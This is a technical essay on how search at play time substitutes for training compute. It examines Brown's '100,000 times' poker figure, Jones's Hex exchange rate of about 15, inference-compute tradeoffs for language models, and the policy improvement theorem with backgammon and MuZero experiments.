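Others have changed the claim when repeating it. Brown spoke of 20 seconds "in a hand," but VentureBeat's own summary describes the program as thinking for 20 seconds before making decisions, and the headline replaces the larger model with 100,000 times more data. Libratus learned by playing against itself, so its developers had no existing dataset to enlarge. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, the notes for a podcast with Brown, equates one unit of inference compute with a model 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. That range is the hosts' wording, in a passage about reasoning models, and they don't tie it to any experiment.

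The number 100,000 also appears in poker research with other meanings. Quartz's *How poker-playing AI Libratus is learning to negotiate better than any human* reports Brown's estimate that grouping similar hands made the game 100,000 times less complex. That estimate doesn't measure what search added.

### The experiment behind the number

Brown, in *RL for LLMs*, his slides for a Stanford course in 2026, credits a chart of "scaling in a medium-sized poker game" to the 2017 paper on safe and nested subgame solving. (An older set of slides, Brown's *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, also has a chart for a medium-sized game, but it varies the number of values the search uses at its depth limit, not the size of the blueprint.)

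In the 2017 paper, Brown and Sandholm compared safe and unsafe search in two two-round games, which differ in how many actions they allow, and one three-round game. Their blueprints treated every hand separately until the last round, where they sorted the combinations of private and shared cards into groups. For each sequence of bets, the last round has 1,286,792 distinct card situations in the two-round games and 55,190,538 in the three-round game. The three-round blueprint had 200 groups, so it applied the same strategy to about 276,000 situations per group on average.

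The exploitability figures in the previous section were for the finest blueprint of each game. Brown and Sandholm also tested coarser blueprints, and the table gives the results in bb/100.

| Game | Groups in the last round | Blueprint alone | With search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small two-round | 200 | 8.9 | 0.96 | 9.3 times |
| | 2,000 | 3.7 | 0.49 | 7.6 times |
| | 30,000 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 5.3 times |
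| Large two-round | 200 | 28.4 | 4.9 | 5.8 times |
| | 2,000 | 16.5 | 3.7 | 4.4 times |
| | 30,000 | 4.1 | 0.88 | 4.7 times |
| Three-round | 200 | 68.5 | 11.3 | 6.0 times |
| | 2,000 | 46.5 | 8.3 | 5.6 times |
| | 20,000 | 34.6 | 7.1 | 4.9 times |

(The paper prints thousandths of a big blind per hand, so its 9.128 for the small game with 30,000 groups is 0.91 bb/100, not 9.1.)

The search column shows reach subgame solving with estimated opt-out payoffs and scaled-up gifts. A two-round game has 1,755 essentially different sets of three shared cards, each starting its own subgame. Dividing a gift safely among so many subgames leaves much of it unused, because many of them don't need their share. Brown and Sandholm therefore also tried scaling the gifts up by a factor of 1,755, which weakened the theoretical guarantee but lowered exploitability in all nine cases.

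In the three-round game, the 200-group blueprint with search had an exploitability of 11.3 bb/100, compared with 34.6 for a blueprint with 100 times as many groups and no search. This difference was measured directly, and it covers the same hundredfold increase that Brown says took him three years.

### From exploitability to a multiple

The benefit of search can be expressed as a multiple of model size by estimating how many groups a blueprint would need to do equally well without search. Measurements from the two-round games are enough to make this estimate. In the small game, search on 200 groups reached 0.96 bb/100, and the blueprint alone reached 0.91 with 30,000 groups. Interpolating between the measurements on logarithmic scales gives about 27,000 groups, or 137 times the original number. The same calculation gives 107 times for the large game.

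Neither game could produce a factor of 100,000, because a blueprint with a separate entry for every situation would have only about 6,400 times as many groups as the coarsest blueprint. If the multiple refers to groups, the chart must therefore show the three-round game, where the limit is about 276,000.

In that game the answer lies beyond the measured range. Going from 200 to 20,000 groups reduced exploitability from 68.5 to 34.6, so each tenfold increase multiplied it by about 0.71. If that rate continued, matching the search would take

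```
log(68.5 / 11.3) / log(1 / 0.71) ≈ 5.26 tenfold increases
10^5.26 ≈ 180,000
```

or about 36 million groups. The paper doesn't state this multiple or any other, but the calculation lands close enough to 100,000 to suggest that Brown obtained his figure in a similar way. Other search methods from the same experiment give quite different answers. All of those in the next table start from the 200-group blueprint.

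| Search method, three-round game | Exploitability (bb/100) | Equivalent increase in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Re-solving | 45.5 | 12 times |
| Maxmargin | 42.8 | 19 times |
| Unsafe | 13.0 | 71,000 times (extrapolated) |
| Estimated opt-out payoffs | 12.1 | 120,000 times (extrapolated) |
| Reach solving with estimates | 11.3 | 180,000 times (extrapolated) |

The two safe methods, re-solving and Maxmargin, helped only as much as making the model 12 to 19 times larger. The methods that matched a model tens or hundreds of thousands of times larger lack the safety guarantee. In the large two-round game, the finest blueprint with unsafe search was more exploitable than the coarsest blueprint without search (39.7 vs. 28.4 bb/100).

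The extrapolation is also unreliable. The second tenfold increase in groups brought less improvement than the first. At that slower rate, the multiple would be about 560,000, which means 113 million groups in a game with only 55 million situations. That is impossible, because a blueprint with one entry per situation loses no detail and can come as close to equilibrium as the computation allows. The curve must therefore drop to almost zero somewhere between 20,000 and 55 million groups.

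The multiple depends heavily on the point at which extra groups start to help more. In both two-round games, this happened once each group contained fewer than about 640 situations. The finest blueprint in the three-round game still had about 2,760 per group. If extra groups started to help more at the same point and to the same degree in that game, the multiple would be about 2,600, but nobody has measured whether they do. The published results show only that the true figure for this game is above 100 and below 276,000.

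### Why the multiple is so large

The size of the multiple depends as much on how little larger tables help as on how much search helps. Starting from 200 groups, search reduced exploitability by a similar factor in the large two-round game (5.8) and the three-round game (6.0). Matching that reduction without search would take 107 times as many groups in the two-round game and perhaps 180,000 times as many in the three-round game. The multiples differ so much because the blueprint alone improved slowly in the three-round game, where a tenfold increase in groups removed only about 29% of the exploitability.

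A factor of 100,000 is also possible only if the starting blueprint is very coarse. If a developer started with the 20,000-group blueprint instead of the 200-group one, search would still cut its exploitability almost fivefold, but the largest possible multiple would be 2,760, because a blueprint with 2,760 times as many groups would already cover every situation separately.

The blueprints in this experiment are coarse only in the last round, and the search recomputes that whole round, treating every hand separately. The program therefore never plays the coarse part of the blueprint and uses it only to estimate values. The remaining exploitability comes from those estimates and from play in earlier rounds, which the blueprint had adapted to a coarse last round.

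The multiple also depends on the kind of weakness in the blueprint. In the test of nested solving, the blueprint lacked one of the opponent's bet sizes, and search cut exploitability more than tenfold. Adding card groups could not have achieved this, because the blueprint already treated every hand separately, so the multiple would be infinite. However, a developer could have removed the weakness by adding the missing bet size to the blueprint.

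### What "larger" and "longer" mean for a blueprint

A blueprint of this kind is a table in which each row holds the probabilities of the available actions for one group of hands after one sequence of bets. Grouping hands more finely adds rows. In the Lex Fridman interview, Brown compares the precomputed strategy to a neural network, and the two play the same role in a program that adds search. But a larger network can improve play everywhere at once, because its weights are used in many different decisions, while a new row in a table affects play only in the situations it covers.

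Brown's *Equilibrium Finding* slides describe a later method, Deep CFR, which replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the visible cards and the betting and estimates the regret of each action. It doesn't need to group hands, and in limit hold'em it was competitive with tables that used expert-designed groupings. Nobody can convert a number of groups into a number of weights, so the 100,000-fold result in poker doesn't predict how much search would help a neural network, let alone a language model.

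"100,000 times larger" is misleading even as a statement about tables. The three-round blueprint stores the second round in full detail, however few groups it has in the third. The second round has 1,286,792 situations, each needing at least two probabilities of eight bytes, so it takes up at least 20 megabytes. The complete strategy for the game, with no grouping, takes 35 gigabytes. The largest possible table is therefore at most about 1,700 times the size of the smallest, and only the number of groups in the last round can grow by a factor of 100,000.

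The 2017 experiment didn't vary training time. The second half of Brown's claim, about training 100,000 times longer, probably refers to the time needed to solve the larger game. Quartz reports that a simplified game twice as large would need twice as much time and memory to solve. Each pass over a table with more rows takes longer, so the two factors of 100,000 describe the same increase. Multiplying them, as one might for a network with more weights and more training data, would incorrectly give a ten-billion-fold increase in computation.

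### Exploitability is not winnings

Brown's talk referred to "performance," but the figures measure exploitability. The starting blueprint was very weak by this measure. Its exploitability of 68.5 bb/100 is close to what a player loses by folding every hand. An ordinary opponent couldn't find most of the blueprint's weaknesses, so it would lose far less in a real match, and fixing them would gain far less money.

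In Libratus's games against Baby Tartanian8, search added only about 7 bb/100. Brown and Sandholm didn't play the 200-group blueprint with search against a much finer one, so their results can't show how many times larger a blueprint would need to be to win as much without search. That multiple would also depend on the opponent.

### Twenty seconds and ten milliseconds

The 2017 paper does not report how long the searches took in these experiments, so the 20 seconds must come from elsewhere. Modicum averaged 20 seconds for a whole hand, but its developers reported match results and no comparison with larger blueprints.

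According to TwinMind's *AI Won't Plateau — if We Give It Time To Think*, a machine-generated summary of the TED talk, the older program made each decision in 10 milliseconds. Dividing 20 seconds by 10 milliseconds gives 2,000, but this compares a time per hand with a time per decision. If the older program made four decisions in a hand, it would need 40 milliseconds, and the ratio would be 500. If Brown meant 20 seconds per decision, as in VentureBeat's summary, 2,000 would be right. The 10-millisecond figure can apply only to decisions that the program looked up, because Claudico already solved the last betting round during play.

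The search time alone doesn't account for the hardware. Twenty seconds on all 1,200 of Libratus's processor cores is 24,000 core-seconds, or 6.7 core-hours. If looking up a stored action takes 10 milliseconds on one core, a 20-second search uses 2.4 million times as much computation as one lookup. The searching program therefore improved with a smaller table but used far more inference compute. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much training compute the alternative needs.

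### What can be said for the claim

Search has a real advantage here because it has to cover far fewer situations than a full table. A table must contain a strategy for every hand with every set of shared cards, because nobody knows in advance which will come up. A search that starts after the fourth shared card appears can take those four cards as given. Each player can then hold at most 1,128 different hands, the number of pairs in the remaining 48 cards, compared with the 55 million situations that the full table must cover for each betting sequence. The search can therefore treat every hand separately while handling about one 49,000th as many situations. It can also ignore every earlier line of betting except the one that took place. Together, these reductions make a saving of five orders of magnitude in poker seem plausible.

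Search saves less computation as the program plays more hands, because it has to search each time but would compute a table only once. In the three-round game, over enough hands, it would be better to compute the complete 35-gigabyte strategy and store it. Full no-limit hold'em is far too large for a complete table, so search keeps its advantage there.

A rough calculation suggests that search was the cheaper way to improve Libratus, even if the factor of 100,000 is much too high. According to Brown's slides, the program's 3 million core hours of training cost about $100,000. Searching for 20 seconds on 1,200 cores in every one of the 120,000 hands against the professionals would have taken 800,000 core hours, or about $27,000 at the same price. Training 100,000 times longer would have cost $10 billion. If search was worth only a hundredfold increase in training, which is in the range that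 Brown and Sandholm measured, the training would still have needed 300 million core hours, about 375 times as much as the search. This assumes that results from the small games carry over to the full one, which nobody has tested.

Brown's figure is therefore a plausible extrapolation from one reduced form of poker, but he presented it as a finding. In tests on a three-round version of hold'em, a detailed search of the last round cut the exploitability of a very coarse blueprint sixfold, to about a third of that of a blueprint with 100 times as many groups and no search. In the two-round games, the same kind of search matched the effect of using roughly 110 to 140 times as many groups. These figures compare one amount of search with several sizes of table, so they don't show in general how much training a given amount of search can replace. Measuring that requires varying both, as a later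 study did with the board game Hex.

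## At what rate can search replace training?

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) varied both training and search in the game Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. Hex suits the experiment because its rules work on a board of any size. Hex games also can't end in a draw, so draws don't compress the Elo ratings as they do in chess.

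Jones trained AlphaZero-style players on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with many amounts of compute, mainly to learn whether experiments on small boards, which take little compute, can predict results on large ones. They can, because the strength reached with a fixed amount of compute falls predictably as the board grows. On each board, the rating of the best players rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute until it levelled off near perfect play.

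*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) gives the slope of that line as an exponent of about 1.3. If one player has k times as much training compute as another, the odds in its favour are k^1.3 to 1. Ten times the compute therefore gives odds of 20 to 1, or about 520 Elo points. Jones's rule of thumb, that a player with twice the compute wins about two-thirds of its games, corresponds to an exponent of 1, or 400 Elo points for ten times the compute.

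### Fifteen times the search for ten times the training

Jones trained players using 64 simulations a move, then took those trained on the 9×9 board and varied only their search at playing time, from 1 simulation a move to 512. Among players of equal strength, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search compute needed by a factor of about 15.

A tenfold increase in training reduces the search needed by a factor of 15, which Jones's introduction calls "a similar factor". The gap between the two factors grows with each step, so a hundredfold increase in training reduces the search needed by a factor of 15 × 15 = 225. In the other direction, a player with a tenth of the training needs 15 times the search to keep up, so search replaces training at slightly worse than one for one.

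Jones gives no equation for the exchange and no measure of how well it fits, so 15 is best read as an approximate figure. A constant rate of this kind means that all players of a given strength satisfy

```
search compute per move × (training compute)^1.18 = constant
```

because 10^1.18 is about 15. The table shows three players that would be equally strong under this rule. The unit is one evaluation of the network, and all three networks are the same size.

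| Player | Training compute | Search compute per move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 450 |
| B | 10 billion | 30 |
| C | 100 billion | 2 |

Beyond player C, more training can replace only a little more search, because a search needs at least one simulation. The largest cut in search that Jones's experiment allowed, from 512 simulations to one, would take about 200 times as much training if each tenfold increase in training allows a fifteenfold cut in search. That is far below the factor of 100,000 that Brown gave for poker, but the two aren't directly comparable because his figure refers to the size of a table.

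Jones argues that search at playing time can replace so much training because it has to find a good move only for the position on the board, while training has to improve the network's play across all the positions it might meet. Player A makes up for 9 billion fewer training evaluations with only 420 extra evaluations a move. The search in poker had the same advantage. This argument explains why search takes so little computation each time, but it doesn't predict a rate of 15 rather than 5 or 100.

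### The rate depends on the player's strength

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated and extended the Hex experiment for the research organisation Epoch AI. They found that the rate changes as players improve. Their model of a player's rating is

```
Elo = E + f(log of training compute) + g(log of simulations per move)
```

where E is a constant and f and g are S-shaped curves that start flat, rise and level off. They fitted it only to players whose network size grew with training compute according to one fixed rule, so that network size wouldn't distort the effect of search. In this model, a given amount of search adds the same number of points to a weak network as to a strong one. That wasn't true of Darkforest in Go, whose better networks gained less from search.

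Among weak players, it took about 40 times as much search to replace a tenfold increase in training. Among strong players, it took about 13 times as much search to replace a 40-fold increase in training, or about five times as much for each tenfold increase. Jones's factor of 15 lies between the two.

The rate changes because the gains from training and from search level off at different points. In these experiments, larger networks alone could not bring a player within about 500 Elo points of perfect play, a gap at which it would score about 5% against a perfect opponent. Any further improvement required more simulations. Close to perfect play, neither training nor search could replace the other.

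*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) proposes a general formula for curves made of several straight stretches joined by smooth bends. Villalobos and Atkinson used a version of it for f and g. The paper applies the formula to one of Jones's networks as the number of simulations at playing time grows. The network was trained with 64 simulations a move, and only the playing-time search varies along the curve, so the differences in strength come entirely from that search. The formula accurately predicted results beyond the range used to fit it, which suggests that the gains from search in Hex change smoothly and don't stop abruptly.

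### Do other games give the same rate?

The rate at which search can replace training depends on how steeply strength rises with each, and either slope can differ between games. Neumann and Gros measured how strength rises with training in Connect Four and in Pentago, where the aim is to line up five pieces and each move is followed by rotating a quarter of the board. They rated 1,326 Connect Four players and 714 Pentago players, nearly all of them running up to 300 simulations a move.

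The exponent for training compute was 0.55 in both games. Ten times the training compute therefore gave odds of about 3.5 to 1, or 220 Elo points, less than half the gain in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why the gain was smaller, but they suggest that the games themselves or a difference in network design may be responsible. They varied only the width of their networks, while Jones varied both width and depth. If search gained as much in Connect Four as in Hex, less search could replace a tenfold increase in training, but Neumann and Gros didn't measure this.

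In a related experiment, Neumann and Gros gave fully trained Connect Four players the same amount of computation per move, so players with larger networks had to run fewer simulations. The smallest networks ran up to 100 times as many simulations as the largest. Larger networks still played better up to a certain size, which was greater when the players had more computation. AlphaGo's developers had faced the same tradeoff when a slower policy network that was better on its own did badly inside the search.

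The best network size also tends to grow with training compute. In Connect Four and Pentago, it grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in compute. If the same held in Go and chess, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have become stronger with the same training compute by using networks up to 100 times larger. Each simulation would then have taken much more computation, which is a good reason to keep the network small if the program has to search under a time limit.

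A larger network doesn't always help, even with the number of simulations fixed. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that programs playing checkers and Oware, a game of capturing seeds, improved with network size up to a point and then got worse. The larger networks were more accurate on late positions that mattered little and less accurate on important early ones. A developer who trained a larger network of this kind to reduce search could end up with a weaker player.

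Search without learned guidance is a poor substitute for training. In *hexbot part 4*, aji (2026) measured how many random playouts a Hex program using MCTS without a network needed to break even with a trained network that didn't search. The number of playouts went as high as 100 million, the most aji's laptop could handle in a reasonable time, and aji concluded that the latest versions of the network were much stronger than the unguided search. Jones's exchange rate is for players that all have a trained network.

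### What a doubling of search is worth

Jones's rate also gives a rough estimate of the gain from each doubling of search in Hex. If ten times the training is worth 520 Elo points, then 15 times the search should be worth about the same. Fifteen times is about 3.9 doublings, so each doubling should be worth about 130 points on the steep part of the curve. AlphaGo gained similar amounts from doubling its search threads, while AlphaZero gained far less against Stockfish, partly because of draws.

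A steady gain per doubling of search appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) warns that such charts make progress look as if it takes less compute than it does, because each equal gain multiplies the compute required. At 130 points per doubling, a gain of 1,300 points would take 1,024 times as much search, more than Jones tested.

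The rate at which search replaces training depends on the search method as well as the game, because a better method can make the line steeper. In the best case, alpha-beta search halves the exponent in the number of evaluations compared with examining every possible move sequence, so a search that would have taken a million evaluations takes about a thousand.

### Training once or searching at every move

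Search uses compute at every move, so whether more search or more training takes less compute overall depends on how many moves the program will play. The next table gives the total compute for the three equally strong players from the earlier example, in billions of network evaluations.

| Moves played | A: least training, most search | B | C: most training, least search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | **1.45** | 10.03 | 100 |
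| 100 million | 46 | **13** | 100.2 |
| 10 billion | 4,501 | 310 | **120** |

B takes less total computation than A after about 21 million moves, when A's extra 420 evaluations per move have used up the 9 billion it saved in training. C takes less than B after about 3.2 billion moves.

The cheapest mix of training and search follows from the exponent of 1.18. Spending 1% more on training reduces the search cost needed for the same strength by about 1.18%. Total cost is lowest when the extra spending on training equals the saving on search, which happens when search over the program's whole lifetime costs about 85% as much as training. A developer who expects to spend far more than that on search should train longer, and one who expects to spend far less should train less and search more.

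Under the same rule, a program that has to play ten times as many moves should get about 2.9 times as much training and about 3.5 times less search per move, which raises its total compute only 2.9-fold. This applies only while the exchange rate between training and search holds, and Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* puts the usual limit at a few orders of magnitude.

ELF OpenGo, an open-source program based on AlphaGo Zero, was trained for two weeks on 2,000 GPUs, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). In play, one GPU could run 16,000 of its simulations in nine seconds, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). If the GPUs were equally fast, the training used about as much GPU time as 270 million nine-second moves.

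If Jones's rate also held for ELF OpenGo, a version with a tenth of the training and nine seconds of search per move would be as strong as the fully trained version with 0.6 seconds. It would save 2.2 billion GPU-seconds of training but use an extra 8.4 GPU-seconds on each move. The extra search would use up the saving after about 260 million moves, or 3.5 million games at 75 moves per player. A research group playing a few thousand test games would therefore use less compute overall with less training and more search, while a server playing millions of games a month would soon use less with the fully trained version.

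More efficient training lowers the break-even point. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* introduces KataGo, another open-source Go program, which learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF by the paper's measure. If ELF's training had used one-fiftieth of the compute, the fully trained version would have started saving compute overall after about 70,000 games.

### How many orders of magnitude can be traded?

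Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that tree search in Hex, one of five techniques they studied, could reduce training compute by at most about 1.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 40, in exchange for the same increase in inference compute. For most tasks done by language models, they expected that one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute could replace about one order of magnitude of training compute. For tasks where a verifier can easily check many attempts, such as programming problems with automatic tests, they thought that five to six orders of magnitude more inference might replace three to four of training. They had low confidence in this wider range because it came from extending a curve over twice the span of the data.

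A later comparison of language models came close to Jones's rate. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To reach the same score, a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens (pieces of text) instead of 111,300, or about 14 times as many. (The article gives the increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but its token counts come to 1.2.) The agreement with Hex may be a coincidence, because a model trained with less compute is often smaller and needs less computation for each token.

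The number of uses matters for language models too. Villalobos and Atkinson imagined 300 million people each asking one question a day, with 1,000 tokens per question. Answering them for a year would take about ten times as much computation as training a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. A company in that position has good reason to train a smaller model for longer than would otherwise be efficient, because each answer then takes less computation. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, by Roberts, Cho and colleagues (April 2026), reaches a similar conclusion for models that make several attempts at each problem, since every attempt adds to the computation spent on use.

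A safety test or an internal research project needs far fewer answers, so it can use much more computation for each one. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore expected that companies could run more capable versions of their models internally than they could afford to offer the public.

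## Why does search improve a fixed policy, and where does the gain stop?

Programs that play Hex, Go and poker became stronger with search although their weights or blueprints stayed the same. A theorem from policy iteration, a method Ronald Howard described in 1960, explains why this should happen.

### The policy improvement theorem

Suppose a player follows a policy μ. The theorem needs two exact values, which a real program can only estimate, and a new policy μ' built from them:

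```
V(s)    = expected result from position s if the player follows μ to the end
Q(s, a) = expected result from s if the player takes action a, then follows μ to the end
μ'(s)   = the action with the highest Q(s, a)
```

If V'(s) is the expected result of following μ' to the end, the theorem states that

```
V'(s) ≥ V(s) for every position s
```

A player who always takes the action with the highest true value under a policy never does worse than that policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the improvement is strict unless the policy is already optimal.

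The proof replaces μ with μ' one move at a time. At the current position, the action that μ would choose is among the options, so taking the best option and then returning to μ is worth at least as much as following μ throughout. The same argument applies at each later position, until μ' has replaced μ for the rest of the game. In a two-player game, the values are for an opponent who plays in a particular way, and the guarantee holds against that opponent.

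The guarantee also depends on the values being right. Suppose a policy always plays a move that wins 50% of the time, and the only alternative wins 40%. A search evaluates both moves, but each evaluation is independently 15 percentage points too high or too low, with equal probability. A quarter of the time, the search rates the better move at 35% and the worse one at 55%, so it switches to the worse move. On average, adding search lowers the win rate from 50% to 47.5%.

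With 20 alternatives that each win 40%, the search almost certainly estimates at least one of them at 55%. It then picks a worse move whenever it underrates the good one, which is half the time, and the average loss doubles to 5 points. Considering more moves makes the result worse because the search picks the move with the highest estimate, which tends to be too high.

The search would never choose the worse move if no error exceeded 5 points, half the gap between the moves. Averaging can bring errors down to that level, since the average of 100 independent evaluations has a typical error of 1.5 points instead of 15. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all 100 evaluations share.

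### One step of lookahead as a Newton step

The theorem doesn't say how large the improvement will be. The control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas has an explanation of why it is often large, which starts from the Bellman equation:

```
V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s' | s, a) × V(s') ]
```

Here r is the immediate reward for action a, p is the probability that a leads to position s', and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that reduces the weight of later rewards. The optimal value function satisfies this equation at every position.

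A game with a single position shows how the explanation works. On each turn, the player chooses one of three options.

| Option | Points now | Chance of another turn | Total if chosen every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 80% | 2.5 |
| Patient | 0.3 | 90% | 3 |

The Bellman equation for this game is V = max(1, 0.5 + 0.8V, 0.3 + 0.9V), and its solution is 3. Suppose the player's value function estimates V at 1. Looking one step ahead, the player rates the options at 1, 1.3 and 1.2 and chooses Middle. Choosing Middle on every turn earns 2.5 points, only 0.5 short of perfect play, even though the estimate of V was 2 points too low.

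Newton's method produces the same numbers. It solves an equation by drawing the tangent to a curve at the current guess and taking the point where the tangent crosses zero as the next guess. In this game, each option is a straight line, and the right-hand side of the Bellman equation equals the highest line at each value of V. At a guess of 1, the highest line is Middle, so that line is the tangent. Solving V = 0.5 + 0.8V gives 2.5, which is what the player earns by always choosing Middle. At 2.5, the highest line is Patient, and a second step reaches 3.

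*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies this view to programs in general. Training supplies the starting guess, and search during play performs the Newton step. A mediocre value function can support strong play because it only has to select the right line. In the example, any estimate above 2, even an absurd 10, leads to perfect play, but an estimate below 0.625 makes the player stop at once and earn only 1.

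Looking further ahead improves the starting guess. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, only one step of a deep lookahead counts as a Newton step, while each of the others shrinks the error in the value function by the factor γ. In the example, γ is the chance of another turn. A player who starts from the estimate of 1 and looks six turns ahead raises it to just above 2, and so finds Patient.

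This shrinkage can't explain much of the gain from deep search in Go, where γ is 1 and the formula gives no reduction in error. Even with the discount of 0.997 that DeepMind used for Atari video games, ten levels of search would shrink the error by only 3%. Deep search in Go more likely helps because it reaches positions closer to the end of the game, which are easier to judge.

*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* goes further and claims that the Newton step largely determines the quality of play, while training is secondary. The evidence from Go doesn't support this as a general rule, since AlphaGo's search without either network was no stronger than its policy network without search. A single Newton step can also do poorly if it starts too far from the solution. *On-line Policy Iteration with Policy Switching for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that there is no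 general rule for choosing a good starting point, and that the evidence for this kind of search, including AlphaZero's, is mainly experimental.

### An early test in backgammon

*On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 1996) reports the experiment closest to the theorem, which is also one of the oldest. The program used a fixed backgammon policy to estimate Q(s, a) directly. For each legal move, about 20 in a typical position, it played the rest of the game many times with random dice, using the fixed policy for both sides. It then chose the move with the best average result.

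This needed a lot of computation. Competing moves often differ by only about 0.01 points, so telling them apart takes 10,000 or more trials for each move. Even when the program dropped hopeless moves early, one decision with search took the fixed policy about a million decisions. An IBM parallel computer with 32 processors made such a decision in 5 to 10 seconds with the simplest networks.

Tesauro and Galperin tried six policies, from random play to TD-Gammon, a neural network that Tesauro had trained by self-play. They graded each player on about 800 test positions by the average number of points it gave up per move.

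| Fixed policy | Loss per move without search | Loss with search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 times |
| Simple network with added noise | 0.0665 | 0.0175 | 3.8 times |
| Simple network | 0.0400 | 0.0124 | 3.2 times |
| Simple network with extra features | 0.0291 | 0.0075 | 3.9 times |
| Small self-play network | 0.0152 | 0.0032 | 4.8 times |
| TD-Gammon | 0.0120 | 0.0018 | 6.6 times |

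Search also improved play in full games. The network with added noise played like a human beginner and lost an average of 0.65 points a game to TD-Gammon, which played at a strong advanced level even without lookahead. With search, the noisy network lost an average of only 0.02 points a game.

The starting policy still mattered. Search removed 60% of the random player's losses, but even with search that player gave up twice as many points as the beginner-level network did without it.

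Tesauro and Galperin were surprised by the size of the gains, because the theory guarantees only some improvement. They also noticed that stronger policies seemed to gain more, which would fit the rapid convergence of Newton's method near a solution. The evidence for this pattern is weak. The two strongest networks were too slow to play each trial to the end, so the program stopped after 7 or 11 steps and used the network's own estimate. With a faster, less thorough version of this search, the reductions were by factors of 3.5 and 4.5, close to those of the simpler networks. TD-Gammon had also produced the data used to grade the test positions, which may have made its own result look better than it should.

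Darkforest showed the opposite pattern, probably because its playouts stayed crude. In the backgammon experiment, the policy itself played out the trials, so a better policy also gave better evaluations.

### What the theory requires

Each part of the Bellman equation corresponds to something the program needs:

- **A correct model of what each action leads to.** This supplies p. In backgammon, the rules and the odds of the dice provide it exactly, and Tesauro and Galperin call the ability to simulate the environment the main requirement of their method.
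- **A known goal.** This supplies r. A backgammon program can count the points at the end of every simulated game.
- **Evaluations that distinguish good moves from bad ones better than chance.** These stand in for V at the positions where the search stops. They can be wrong in absolute terms, as the estimate of 10 was, provided that they rank the moves well enough.

There must also be room for improvement, and an excellent policy leaves little, as in Hanabi.

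### MuZero in Go and Atari

DeepMind's MuZero searches without being given the rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaces the rules with a neural network that learns to predict the consequences of actions. The network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and an action, it predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward, and from each hidden state it predicts a policy and a value. MCTS runs entirely on these predictions. The hidden states don't have to describe the real board or screen, because the network is trained only to predict rewards, policies and values.

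In Go, this learned model worked as well as the real rules. MuZero trained with 800 simulations a move, which took about 0.1 seconds. When Schrittwieser and colleagues let the trained program search for up to 10 seconds a move, it kept improving and matched AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules.

The same method gained much less from search across 57 Atari games. The program trained with 50 simulations per decision, but it already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to playing the raw network's choice. More simulations raised its average score slightly until about 100, after which the score levelled off and then fell a little.

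Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The learned model may be less accurate in Atari than in Go, which would violate the first condition, or the policy may have absorbed the benefits of search during training, which would leave little room for improvement. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, but a later experiment partly does.

### More useful in training than in play

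Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2020) trained versions of MuZero that used search at different stages. The eight tasks were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small version of Pacman called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and the control of three simulated bodies. They scored each version on a scale where 0 is an untrained policy and 100 is the full program. The table gives the median across the tasks.

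| Where the program used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead in training) | 46.7 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| To compute what the policy should learn | 68.5 |
| For both purposes in training | 90.3 |
| For both purposes in training, and to choose actions afterwards | 100 |

Search during training therefore added about 44 points, while search after training added only about 10. In six of the eight tasks, the program kept at least 88% of its full score without any search after training.

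The exceptions were 9×9 Go and Acrobot, in which the program has to swing up and balance a double pendulum. Without search, the score fell to 56 in Go and 33 in Acrobot. The Go program's win rate against Pachi, an unrelated program, rose from 40% without search to 72% with 150 simulations a move, a gain of about 230 Elo points.

A second experiment, which left out Go, changed only the search in fully trained programs. The normal search scored 7.4 percentage points higher than the raw network. But a search with 625 simulations, at least 12 times as many as in training, scored 4.7 points lower than the normal search. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned model build up as the search goes deeper.

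They then replaced the learned model with each task's real simulator, which makes no errors, but the median gain from searching longer was still only about 2 points. Model errors therefore aren't the main reason for the small gains in most of these tasks. Ms. Pacman may be an exception, because its score more than doubled with 625 simulations on the real simulator. However, the simulator also revealed things the player can't see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

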